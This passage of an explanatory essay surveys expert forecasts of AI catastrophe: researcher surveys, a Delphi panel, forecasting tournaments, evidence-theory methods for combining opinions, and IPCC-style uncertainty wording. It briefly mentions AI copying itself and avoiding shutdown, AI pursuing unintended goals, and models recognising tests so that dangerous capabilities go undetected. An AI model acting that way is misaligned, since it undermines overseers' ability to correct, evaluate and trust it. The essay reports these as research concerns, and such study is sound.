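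Grace and colleagues count these effects as evidence against the accuracy of the forecasts, and note that their respondents are experts in AI rather than in forecasting. The machine-learning researcher Tim van Erven took part and later regretted it. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects that the survey encouraged speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Katja Grace replied that at least one survey should establish whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern. Van Erven's objection is reasonable when the answers are used as risk estimates, although respondents who were given a rough mechanism, loss of control, gave a higher figure. The survey is more useful as a measure of opinion. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents put at least a 10% chance on an outcome as bad as extinction,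 so in 2023 this concern extended beyond campaigners.

### A different 3%

When a team at University College London (UCL) asked over 4,000 AI researchers which one thing worried them most about AI, only 3% named existential risk, according to Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026), a blog post about the team's preprint. More researchers named malicious use (11%), misuse in general (10%), misinformation (9%) and job losses (7%). The 3% figure reached the public in April 2026 through an article in *Nature* on whether warnings of AI doom are realistic.

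The blog's title is a misreading of the last figure. Each researcher could give only one answer, so someone who puts extinction at 10% but worries more about deepfakes would be among the other 97%. Karanam, a member of the UCL team, draws a similar unsupported conclusion in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI*, where she answers the title's question with "Our survey suggests not". The result does show that few researchers think of extinction first, which a survey can't show if its questions mention extinction. This is compatible with the answers from 2023, when 86% of respondents thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern and many of them also saw a serious chance of extinction.

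The UCL survey was larger than the one from 2023, but only 4% of the people it approached responded, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. AI Impacts ran the earlier survey, so it has an interest in the comparison. Still, at that response rate, even a small difference in who replies could turn a result of 3% into 2% or 6%.

Researchers may have become more worried since 2023. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports on a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. In 2023, 35% said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. That question did not offer stopping as an answer, so the wording may explain some of the difference.

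### A panel on 24 risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of harms than extinction, over five years rather than a century. The core team, from MIT and the University of Queensland, ran a Delphi panel of 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. The panel considered 24 risks, from discrimination to weapons.

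For each risk within their expertise, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that governments and companies add no new safeguards against AI risks, and once assuming that they make pragmatic and cost-effective efforts. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or civilisation-scale damage to things like privacy or democracy.

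| Risk | Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030, no new safeguards | With pragmatic safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| AI pursuing unintended goals | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

The panel put 18 of the 24 risks above 10% without new safeguards. With new safeguards, five stayed above 10%, including environmental harm and inequality, and none fell below 5%.

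These figures are much less apocalyptic than they sound. Carlsmith equates $1 trillion with about six Hurricane Katrinas, so $100 billion is less than the damage from one. A loss of that size is also much less severe than a million deaths, and readers can't tell how much of the 21.5% reflects deaths, financial losses or damaged institutions. The team first set the financial threshold at $10 billion and raised it after test participants pointed out that some of the risks already cause more damage than that every year.

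The risks also overlap. If someone used AI to make a biological weapon, the attack could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If 18 separate risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 0.85.

Saeri and colleagues warn against reading their results this way. They did not ask for the chance of at least one catastrophe, and because the risks are probably correlated, that chance could be far below 85%.

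The second column has a different weakness. The team described the safeguards in one sentence because it feared that anything more specific, such as a share of national income, would anchor the answers. One expert may have imagined a few voluntary standards and another a strict licensing system. The drop from 21.5% to 12% is evidence that the panel thinks action would help, but a government can't use it to estimate what any particular measure would achieve.

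Saeri and colleagues recruited most of the panel by invitation. They approached 826 people from their own database or on the recommendation of other participants, and 163 of them completed the survey. The rest signed up through a public form or came through professional networks. Everyone needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk or governance. Between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk. The researchers acknowledge that people who volunteer for such a study may be more worried than other experts, and that people may be especially worried about their own specialty.

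IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that the Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, and that two bank employees were on the panel. Saeri and colleagues write that the bank had no influence on the data or the analysis. Two panelists out of 272 could hardly have changed the averages much, and the choice of whom to invite matters far more.

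### Superforecasters and specialists

Specialists know more about AI, but they rarely have a record of accurate predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) therefore brought specialists together with *superforecasters*, people who had been unusually accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, with 80 superforecasters and 89 specialists in AI and other threats to humanity.

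Because the institute could not wait until 2100 to check the forecasts, it paid bonuses for persuasive reasoning and for correctly predicting other participants' forecasts. Participants who were good at predicting others' forecasts tended to give lower estimates of every catastrophic risk. This is only weak evidence for the lower estimates, because a participant can accurately predict what others will say even when the others are wrong.

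According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median specialist estimated a 6% chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100, and the median superforecaster estimated 1%. The gap was widest for extinction caused by AI, where the median was roughly 3% among AI specialists and 0.38% among superforecasters. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war, which suggests that part of the gap reflects general views about how fragile the world is.

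Part of it could also come from asking for percentages. When researchers asked members of the public about extinction in a different format that included the odds of other unlikely events, the answers fell by a factor of almost a million. A reader of the institute's announcement asked whether experts' estimates would fall as much. An FRI employee, giving a personal view, thought the effect would be smaller because the specialists had mostly formed their views beforehand and superforecasters are used to small probabilities. That is plausible, but even a hundredfold drop would change what the estimates mean for policy.

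The tournament also tested whether the two groups could persuade each other. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views. Some participants blamed the format. One recalled working with a dozen mostly anonymous usernames and waiting more than a week for replies to a forecast, by which time the reasons behind it had faded from memory. Another doubted that such complicated subjects could be discussed adequately in a written comment thread.

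### What eight weeks of argument changed

The institute then tried a smaller format with more contact between participants. In April and May 2023, 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were all specialists, referred by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement.

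Sceptics and people concerned about AI risk estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The sceptics seem to have had little to do with that fall, since half of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed this to politicians and the public starting to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

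Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the remaining gap, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Disagreement about whether powerful AI is coming does not seem to explain it either. The median sceptic thought there was a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of cognitive work, compared with 88% for the concerned group.

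The concerned group expected AI to far exceed human abilities sooner than the sceptics did, and thought it more likely that AI systems would develop goals that could lead to human extinction. The sceptics thought that killing everyone would be hard even for a very advanced AI, and were more confident that society would respond to the danger in time. When the institute asked by what year AI would have displaced humans as the main force shaping the future, the median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics.

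These differences came from a disagreement about what counts as a good reason. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they doubted that arguments with many theoretical steps help much with forecasting. The concerned group started from the fact that many large mammals died out after humans arrived, and they expected something similar when a more intelligent kind of agent appears. This disagreement is close to the one between Narayanan and Kapoor and people who treat arguments like Carlsmith's as evidence. More data on AI's abilities would not directly settle it.

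Participants also looked for *cruxes*, questions with an answer by 2030 that would change their minds. A crux can't be expected to move someone's forecast in a known direction, because a person who expects to be more worried next year should be more worried now. The institute gives an example of a useful question for someone who puts the catastrophe at 25%. There is a 20% chance of an answer that lowers the estimate to 6.2%, and an 80% chance of one that raises it to 29.7%:

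0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%.

One of the best cruxes the groups found was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude that an AI system had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. On average, participants expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the views of a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant. Neither side expected to learn who was right in the next few years.

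The groups' estimates were much closer over a longer period. One group put the chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human life miserable within the next thousand years at 30%, and the other put it at 40%. The sceptics' estimate of 0.12% did not mean they were complacent. One sceptic wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". One participant thought that a 1% and a 25% chance of most people dying called for the same policies, in which case much of the dispute over the number makes no practical difference.

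### Checking the forecasts that have come due

Some of the tournament's short-term questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 of the 172 questions. Four were about AI progress, and participants had given a low probability to the actual outcome of each.

Three of these questions were about scores on standard tests for language models, and the fourth was about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given that a 2.3% chance and the specialists 8.6%. Across all four questions, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7% and the specialists 24.6%.

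There is little evidence that the superforecasters also underestimate the risk of extinction. The four results all came from rapid progress in the same technology, so they are closer to one surprise than to four. Both groups also overestimated progress in climate technology, and their accuracy over all 38 questions was nearly the same. Across all participants, the institute found no significant correlation between the accuracy of short-term forecasts, up to 2024, and estimates of long-term risk, up to 2100.

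The sceptics in the smaller project expected powerful AI this century and still thought extinction very unlikely. Faster progress should worry them somewhat more, since it leaves society less time to respond, but it is weak evidence about whether an advanced AI would want to kill everyone or be able to.

On the 38 questions, individual participants did no better than two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The median may have slightly beaten the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule. This is a reason to prefer a group's median to one person's guess on ordinary questions. The median helps because individual errors partly cancel out, but it does not remove errors that most of the group shares, such as underestimating how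 fast AI will improve.

Extinction forecasts will never get much feedback of this kind. Suppose that the year 2100 arrives without a catastrophe. Someone who had said 0.12% gave that outcome a probability of 99.88%, and someone who had said 20% gave it 80%. The ratio is

0.9988 / 0.80 ≈ 1.25,

so 77 years of survival would favour the sceptic over the concerned forecaster by only five to four. A person who began by thinking the two equally credible would end up 56% confident in the sceptic. If the catastrophe did happen, there might be nobody left to update the score.

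### What the standing panel expects now

Since 2025 the institute has also run a standing panel, which answers new questions every month and sometimes answers old ones again. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes it as a way to track what computer scientists, economists, people in the technology industry and the general public expect from AI. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters.

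The panel made its most direct forecasts of catastrophe in May and June 2026, when the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers for two possible futures. If AI progress is slow and AI remains a capable assistant, the median estimate is 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030, the median estimate is 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100.

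Each figure assumes a particular future, so neither 2% nor 10% is the panel's estimate of the overall risk. Someone who thought the two futures equally likely, with nothing in between, would put it at 6%. The difference between the two figures isn't purely an effect of speed. A world where AI advances that quickly may also have fiercer competition between countries or weaker regulation, which could cause some of the additional deaths.

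Smaller disasters seemed much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. The median was 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Superforecasters were more pessimistic than experts on this question, so the tournament's pattern of experts being more worried than superforecasters does not hold for every kind of harm.

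The exact conditions of a forecast can decide whether it counts as right. The panel gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. The order did not count, though it might seem to, because the models were already on the market.

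The panel's views on AI have shifted too. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares answers from summer 2025 with those from spring 2026. Panelists rated the effect they expected AI to have on society by 2040 against that of earlier technologies, on a ten-point scale where credit cards are at 7 and electricity is at 8. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters, who had underestimated AI progress the most, moved further, from 7.50 to 7.89.

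Even this panel may still be underestimating AI progress. In April and May 2026, its members forecast how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. Task length was measured by how long a human expert would take, and the median forecast was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR reported that a preview of one Anthropic model had reached 3.1 hours.

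The median expert put an 80% chance on the panel agreeing before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, and named 2050 as the median year if that happens. A person who held both views would put the chance of agreement by 2050 at 40% (0.8 × 0.5), so 2050 is not the year by which experts think agreement is more likely than not, though it is easily misquoted that way.

Asking panellists what the panel will agree on gives a clear test for a vague event, but the answers are easy to misread. A forecast that 30% of colleagues will accept some description of the future isn't the same as a 30% chance that the description is true. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its first report on the panel after readers pointed out a problem of this kind, according to the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*.

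### Who agreed to answer

All of these numbers depend on who took part. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives an extreme example. Before an event at Harvard University about existential risk from AI, the audience answered nearly the same question that Grace and colleagues had put to researchers. Their median answer was about 50%, ten times the researchers' figure. The slightly different wording and the advances in AI between the two surveys may explain part of the gap, but people who choose to attend such an event are also likely to be more worried than most.

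Selection also affects expert studies, though more subtly. About 42% of the specialists in the 2022 tournament had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and many people in that movement consider AI a leading threat. The specialists were also more likely to drop out (51% against 19%). A commenter on the announcement suggested that a busy academic who spends months arguing with strangers about the end of the world is probably unusually open to strange ideas. If so, personality may explain part of the gap between the groups.

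Excluding everyone with a prior interest would cause a different bias. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)* (2025) reports that many highly skilled machine learning experts have had little exposure to basic AI safety concepts. Grace and colleagues found that respondents who had thought more about AI risk gave higher estimates. Studying the subject may show people that the danger is real, or people who already fear AI may be the ones who study it. A survey taken at one moment can't distinguish these explanations. It would help to survey a random group of researchers before and after they read the best arguments on both sides.

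The personal p(doom) figures that well-known researchers announce are even more selective, since each of them decides whether to publish one.

### What a median hides

The median is the middle answer, so it doesn't change when people who gave higher answers become more worried. On the broad extinction question in 2023, the median was 5%, but the average was 16% and a quarter of respondents said 19% or more. Newspapers could truthfully have reported either 5% or 16% as AI researchers' estimate.

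Which one is better depends on its use. Suppose that an official thinks a sceptic who says 0.12% and a concerned expert who says 20% are equally likely to be right. Her own probability should be the average,

½ × 0.12% + ½ × 20% ≈ 10%.

If the sceptic lowered his estimate to one in a million, hers would still be about 10%. Averages depend almost entirely on the high estimates, so a few people who enter 90% without much thought can noticeably raise the result. The median reduces their influence, but also that of a well-informed minority with good reasons to be alarmed. The averages in the Delphi study have the first problem, and the medians from the tournament have the second.

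When a group splits into two camps, neither the mean nor the median represents anyone's view. In FRI's smaller project, the median of the 22 participants' estimates would fall between those of the sceptics and the concerned group, at a number that perhaps none of them believed. A chart of all the estimates would show the split.

Even a full chart of responses doesn't show how much each person knows. One respondent may say 10% after months of study, while another may say it because it sounds modest. Evidence theory can record this difference by using two numbers. Belief is the weight of evidence for a claim, and Plausibility is what remains of 100% after subtracting the weight of evidence against it. A respondent who knew almost nothing could then give a range from near 0% to near 100%, whereas a survey that accepts only one number would probably record a guess.

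## Ways of stating uncertainty

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes that experts report Belief and Plausibility alongside their probabilities. It begins with the example of a person who has seen three of a die's six faces. One has a star, two are blank, and each of the other three may or may not have a star.

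A person has seen three faces of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. At least one face is a star, so Belief in a star on the next roll is 1/6, or about 17%. At most four faces can be stars, so the Plausibility of a star is 4/6, or about 67%. If she has to give a single probability, she could answer 1/3, because one of the three faces she has seen is a star. If she saw the hidden faces too, Belief and Plausibility would both equal the ordinary probability.

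Lohn thinks a single probability works well for the roll of a die, where the possible outcomes are known, but badly for AI risk, where most of the uncertainty is about what the possible outcomes are.

### One percentage, several meanings

Suppose two people each give a 10% chance of a catastrophe. One thinks of the risk as something like a roll of a fair ten-sided die, and the other can't decide between an argument for 1% and an argument for 19%. If they had to make one bet today, they should both bet the same way, but only the second has much to gain from further research.

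A range would let readers tell the two apart, if they knew what it covered. It might run from the lowest to the highest answer in a group, or between limits that one person is 90% sure contain the answer. Carlsmith's range of 1% to 10% covers the figures that seem right to him in different moods.

Lohn instead describes an expert's view with three numbers that add up to one: certainty that the catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). The die is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Belief is the first number, and Plausibility is one minus the second. To get a probability, Lohn leaves out the ignorance:

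p = C / (C + N).

For the die, this gives 1/6 divided by 3/6, or 1/3.

Very different triplets can produce the same probability. An expert at [0.25, 0.75, 0] thinks she knows everything relevant and puts the chance of catastrophe at 25%. An expert at [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] has almost no evidence either way, but the formula also gives 25% for him. Her Belief and Plausibility are both 25%, while his are 0.1% and 99.7%. A policymaker who hears only "25%" can't tell whether the expert thinks the evidence is complete or has almost none.

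Lohn applies this to the sceptics and the concerned group in the Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week project, whose first estimates of 0.1% and 25% were 250 times apart. The sceptics could have held [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned group [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. The formula then gives

0.0005 / 0.5 = 0.001 and 0.0005 / 0.002 = 0.25.

Both groups would have a Belief of 0.05%, so they would agree on how strong the evidence for a catastrophe is. They would disagree only about the evidence against it and how much they don't know.

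This is mathematically possible, since nobody asked the groups for triplets. Lohn himself suspects that their Beliefs differed, because the two groups gave such different reasons for their estimates.

### Combining two experts

Suppose expert A is 15% certain that there will be a catastrophe and 85% certain that there won't, while expert B is 20% certain that there will be and 80% certain that there won't. Neither expert is undecided, so their triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.20, 0.80, 0]. Lohn combines them by multiplying each part of A's triplet by each part of B's.

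| | B: catastrophe (0.20) | B: no catastrophe (0.80) |
|---|---|---|
| A: catastrophe (0.15) | 0.03, agreement | 0.12, conflict |
| A: no catastrophe (0.85) | 0.17, conflict | 0.68, agreement |

The conflict adds up to 0.12 + 0.17 = 0.29, and there are several rules for what to do with it. Yager's rule counts it as ignorance, which gives [0.03, 0.68, 0.29]. Dempster's rule removes it and scales up what is left by dividing by 1 − 0.29 = 0.71:

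[0.03 / 0.71, 0.68 / 0.71, 0] ≈ [0.042, 0.958, 0].

Under Dempster's rule, the combined figure is 4.2%, lower than either expert's own. Lohn explains that each expert independently brings evidence against a catastrophe, so together they make a stronger case against it. Under Yager's rule, Belief is 3% and Plausibility is 32%, which is higher than either expert's figure.

Lohn's explanation of the 4.2% assumes that both experts started from even odds. Suppose that both had instead started at 1%, and that separate evidence had moved one to 15% and the other to 20%. Each would then have found evidence *for* a catastrophe. Standard probability theory multiplies their odds and divides by the odds they started from:

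(15/85 × 20/80) / (1/99) ≈ 4.4.

Odds of 4.4 to 1 equal a probability of about 81%. The same two opinions can therefore give a combined probability of 4% or 81%, depending on the probability the experts started from. When neither expert expresses any ignorance, Dempster's rule gives the same answer as starting from 50%, though few people would start with a 50% probability that the world will end.

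The result also depends on what the experts mean by the remaining 85% and 80%. If they mean that they don't know, the triplets are [0.15, 0, 0.85] and [0.20, 0, 0.80]. There is then no conflict, and under both rules Belief rises to

1 − 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.32,

with a Plausibility of 100%. An analyst who has only the 15% and the 20% can't choose between these readings without going back to the experts.

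Dempster's and Yager's rules give closer results when the experts admit a lot of ignorance. If an analyst treats each expert as only 30% reliable, which is another guess, Belief is 7.8% under Dempster's rule and 7.6% under Yager's.

Both rules also assume that the experts have independent evidence. If two AI researchers have read the same papers, either rule would count that evidence twice. For that case Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, a kind of average that, for two experts, multiplies their numbers and takes the square root. If the analyst again treats each expert as 30% reliable, their Beliefs are 4.5% and 6%, and pooling gives 5.2%. Logarithmic pooling is probably the better method for most groups of AI experts.

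### Does the extra arithmetic help?

Dempster's rule can give absurd answers when experts strongly disagree. In an example from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, one doctor is 99% certain that a patient has meningitis and 1% certain of a brain tumour. Another is 99% certain of concussion and 1% certain of a tumour. Because the tumour is the only diagnosis that both doctors consider possible, Dempster's rule makes it 100% certain. Yager's rule gives it a Belief of 0.01% and assigns nearly everything else to ignorance, which is more sensible but of little use for diagnosis. Lohn acknowledges that the rules can produce strange results and that no single one is always right.

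Turning a triplet back into a probability is also a choice. For [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], Lohn's formula gives 25% because the little evidence there is favours "no catastrophe" by three to one. But someone could just as reasonably split the ignorance evenly between the two outcomes, which gives

0.001 + 0.996 / 2 = 0.499,

or about 50%. The formula lets 0.4% of the possible evidence decide the whole answer. This makes some sense for the die, where the visible faces might be a fair sample of the hidden ones. It makes less sense for AI, where what researchers have studied so far may be quite unlike what they haven't.

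Experts have little practice in stating Belief and Plausibility, whereas forecasters have spent years learning to state probabilities and checking them against events. Lohn concedes that Belief and Plausibility may be less accurate for that reason. He thinks they could also be more accurate, if a source's reliability is easier to judge than the truth of its claim. Nobody will be able to check which is more accurate for existential risk.

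Readers can easily mistake a high Plausibility for a high probability. Lohn expects that ignorance about AI may lead to alarmingly large Plausibility figures, which could motivate stronger action. But any claim that nobody has investigated, even an absurd one, has a Plausibility of 100%. An official who hears that a catastrophe is "99.7% plausible" may well think it is 99.7% likely.

The two numbers also don't settle a decision. In the earlier example of a $1 billion rule against a $1 trillion catastrophe, the minister needed to know whether the probability was above 0.1%. In the triplet Lohn assigns to the concerned group, Belief is 0.05% and Plausibility is 99.85%, so the threshold lies between them. It is useful for her to learn that the evidence can't establish whether the probability is above 0.1%, but she still has to decide on the rule.

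Lohn proposes that policymakers keep asking experts for a probability, but also ask how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. These questions need no arithmetic, and they make it harder for an expert to present a guess as a measurement. Lohn reports that the researchers who ran the sceptics' project have since called for giving more weight to alternatives to single probabilities.

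### The climate panel's vocabulary

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science for governments, has tried to solve a similar problem with words. Its *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out two scales for stating uncertainty.

The first scale, for *likelihood*, ties each phrase to a range of probabilities. "Virtually certain" means 99–100%, "very likely" 90–100%, "likely" 66–100%, "about as likely as not" 33–66%, "unlikely" 0–33%, "very unlikely" 0–10% and "exceptionally unlikely" 0–1%. The ranges overlap, so anything that is very likely is also likely.

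The second scale is for *confidence*, which runs from very low to very high and is not a probability. Authors judge it from the evidence (limited, medium or robust) and from how much experts agree (low, medium or high). They must also publish their reasons in what the guidance calls a traceable account. A finding usually has either a likelihood or a confidence level. Authors who give a likelihood should have high confidence in it or say that they don't.

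Mastrandrea and colleagues tell authors not to use "about as likely as not" to mean that they don't know. This rules out a 50% estimate given only because there was no reason to favor either outcome. When a quantity is poorly understood or impossible to measure, authors should give neither a likelihood nor a confidence level. They should instead describe the evidence and the level of agreement, and explain what the answer depends on.

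Lohn's die example shows why this rule is needed. A probability of 1/3 falls on the border between "unlikely" and "about as likely as not", and the range from 17% to 67% overlaps three categories. The phrase "limited evidence" conveys that half the die's faces are hidden, which no likelihood phrase can do.

A panel on AI that adopted these rules could probably not attach a likelihood to human extinction by 2100. Experts' estimates range from well under 1% to over 20%, and the evidence is mostly argument, so the panel would have to write "limited evidence, low agreement". It could be more definite about parts of the question, because Mastrandrea and colleagues ask authors to rate causes and effects separately. For example, it could state high confidence that a certain capability would be dangerous while saying that it doesn't know when the capability will arrive.

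The system is hard to apply even in climate science. Janzwood's *Confident, likely, or both* notes criticism that the IPCC's fifth report used the system inconsistently, and that the differences between its scales for evidence and agreement, for confidence, and for likelihood remain unclear.

### What readers take the words to mean

A defined vocabulary works only if readers use the definitions, and most don't. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, showed 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois 13 sentences based on an IPCC report. For each sentence, the volunteers gave their best estimate of the probability the authors had in mind and the lowest and highest values that would fit. One group saw only the sentences, while another could also open the IPCC's table of definitions at any time.

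The results below show how many people gave a range that lay entirely inside the IPCC's.

| Phrase | No definitions (65 people) | Definitions available (67 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Very likely (above 90%) | 3.1% | 6.0% |
| Likely (above 66%) | 7.7% | 16.4% |
| Unlikely (below 33%) | 9.2% | 23.9% |
| Very unlikely (below 10%) | 4.6% | 7.5% |

This is a strict test, since someone who took "very likely" to mean 85% to 95% would fail it. But about half of each group gave a range for "very unlikely" that lay *entirely* above 10%. The wording of some sentences may have added to the misreadings. One called it very unlikely that heat waves "will not continue to become more frequent", and a reader who missed the "not" would have badly misjudged the probability.

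*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises a much larger study that confirmed the pattern with almost 11,000 responses from 25 samples in 17 languages. In every sample, people understood the phrases as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Most took "very likely" to mean around 70%, according to Fordham University, where Budescu works.

Putting the numbers in the sentence itself, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)", raised the share of people who understood the phrases as intended from 27% to 40%, according to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, a news item about the study. Budescu also suggests changing the definitions to fit how people already use the phrases. He and other researchers worked out new boundaries from what Americans said they meant by the phrases in daily life, then tested them on the British and Australian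 answers. About 40% of those answers matched the new definitions, compared with 26% for the IPCC's.

Even 40% is low for participants who had the right answer in front of them. Budescu told the news site SciDev.Net that some may have let their own opinion of the event influence their answers, although the researchers had stressed that they weren't asking for opinions.

Budescu worries that when readers take these phrases to mean probabilities closer to 50% than intended, the message on climate change is weakened, since many of the IPCC's main warnings are about things that are very likely. For extinction from AI, the same tendency would probably make the warning stronger. Most median estimates from surveys and tournaments are at or below 10%, so if a panel called extinction "very unlikely", many readers would assume a higher probability than the panel intended. Anyone who has a number should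 therefore print it next to the phrase.

### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Experts may hesitate to give a range because they fear it will make them look incompetent. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, ran five experiments with 5,780 people in total to test whether it does.

In one experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global warming. One version of the unemployment text gave only an estimate of 1,484,000 people out of work. A second added a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third replaced the range with a statement that there was "some uncertainty" and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". Across the three topics, average trust in the number, on a scale from 1 to 7, was 4.52 with no uncertainty, 4.31 with the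 range and 3.51 with the verbal statement. Only the verbal statement lowered trust by a statistically significant amount.

The pooled results of the four online experiments are similar. Psychologists conventionally call an effect of 0.2 standard deviations small and one of 0.5 medium. A numerical range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, and a verbal statement lowered it by 0.55. Trust in the source of the number fell by 0.21 with the verbal statement but hardly changed with the range (0.03).

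The fifth experiment took place on the BBC News website in October 2019, with 1,531 readers of a real article about unemployment. Some read that the rate had risen to 3.9%, and others that it had risen to "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". Readers who saw the range thought the figure slightly less certain but trusted it and the statisticians behind it about as much as the others did. The participants were volunteers who already thought well of the statisticians, so a more suspicious public might react differently.

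Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2021), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics on public trust*, ran an international version of earlier research during the COVID-19 pandemic, with 10,519 people in the first study. Across two studies, a vague admission of uncertainty again lowered trust in the information more than a range did, but it lowered trust in the source in only one of them. They advise communicators not to replace a range with a general remark that the figure is uncertain.

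That is good advice for someone who has a range, but these experiments all used quantities that statisticians can measure. The range for British unemployment came from a survey with a known margin of error. A range for p(doom) comes from people who disagree, and is far wider. Van der Bles and colleagues acknowledge that people may struggle more with uncertainty about the future than with uncertainty about facts. In one of their experiments, halving or doubling the width of the range did not significantly change how uncertain people thought the number was. Readers may therefore not notice how much less informative "1% to 20%" is than "3.7% to 4.1%".

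Disagreement among experts may also affect trust differently from a margin of error. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, a review that treats the two separately, describes a Canadian experiment with a fictitious scenario in which experts had not reached a consensus about a micro-organism in tap water. Participants trusted the government marginally more when it called the organism a potential risk and recommended precautions. This scenario is closer to the situation with AI, but one small effect in an invented case is weak support for any rule about how to warn people.

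### How the International AI Safety Report words its doubt

The International AI Safety Report is the closest AI equivalent to an IPCC assessment. The IPCC uses "likely" to mean a probability of at least 66%, but the introduction to the AI report does not assign probability ranges to words like "likely" or "plausible". Readers therefore have to guess what probability Bengio and colleagues mean when they write that general-purpose AI "will likely automate a wide range of cognitive tasks".

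Bengio and colleagues use "plausible" much as Lohn uses Plausibility. Their four scenarios for 2030 range from stalled to accelerating progress, and they call all four plausible. At most one of the four can happen, so their probabilities can't add up to more than 100%, but each can have a high Plausibility if there is little evidence against it. Calling them all plausible reflects how little anyone knows, but it gives a government no reason to prepare for one scenario more than another.

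They give numbers for questions that can be checked later. For example, they report that experts saw a 50% chance of AI models reaching 55% accuracy by 2027 on the undergraduate-level problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics test. On loss of control, they write that expert opinion on the likelihood "varies greatly", and they list what evidence is missing. This is close to what the IPCC's rules would require for a finding with limited evidence and low agreement, and it is better than an average that hides the disagreement.

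The weaker passages are the ones without any qualification. In their summary, Bengio and colleagues state that "current systems lack the capabilities to pose such risks". The IPCC's guidance allows authors to state a finding as fact when the evidence is overwhelming, but Bengio and colleagues also warn that models increasingly recognise tests, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. Their claim may well have been right about the systems of late 2025, but it needed a confidence level.

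The phrase "some experts" is also vague, because it could mean a handful of people or half the field. Bengio and colleagues use it for those who consider human extinction plausible. The 2023 survey of AI researchers is more informative, because it gives the share of respondents who saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

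## Tests, incidents and risk models

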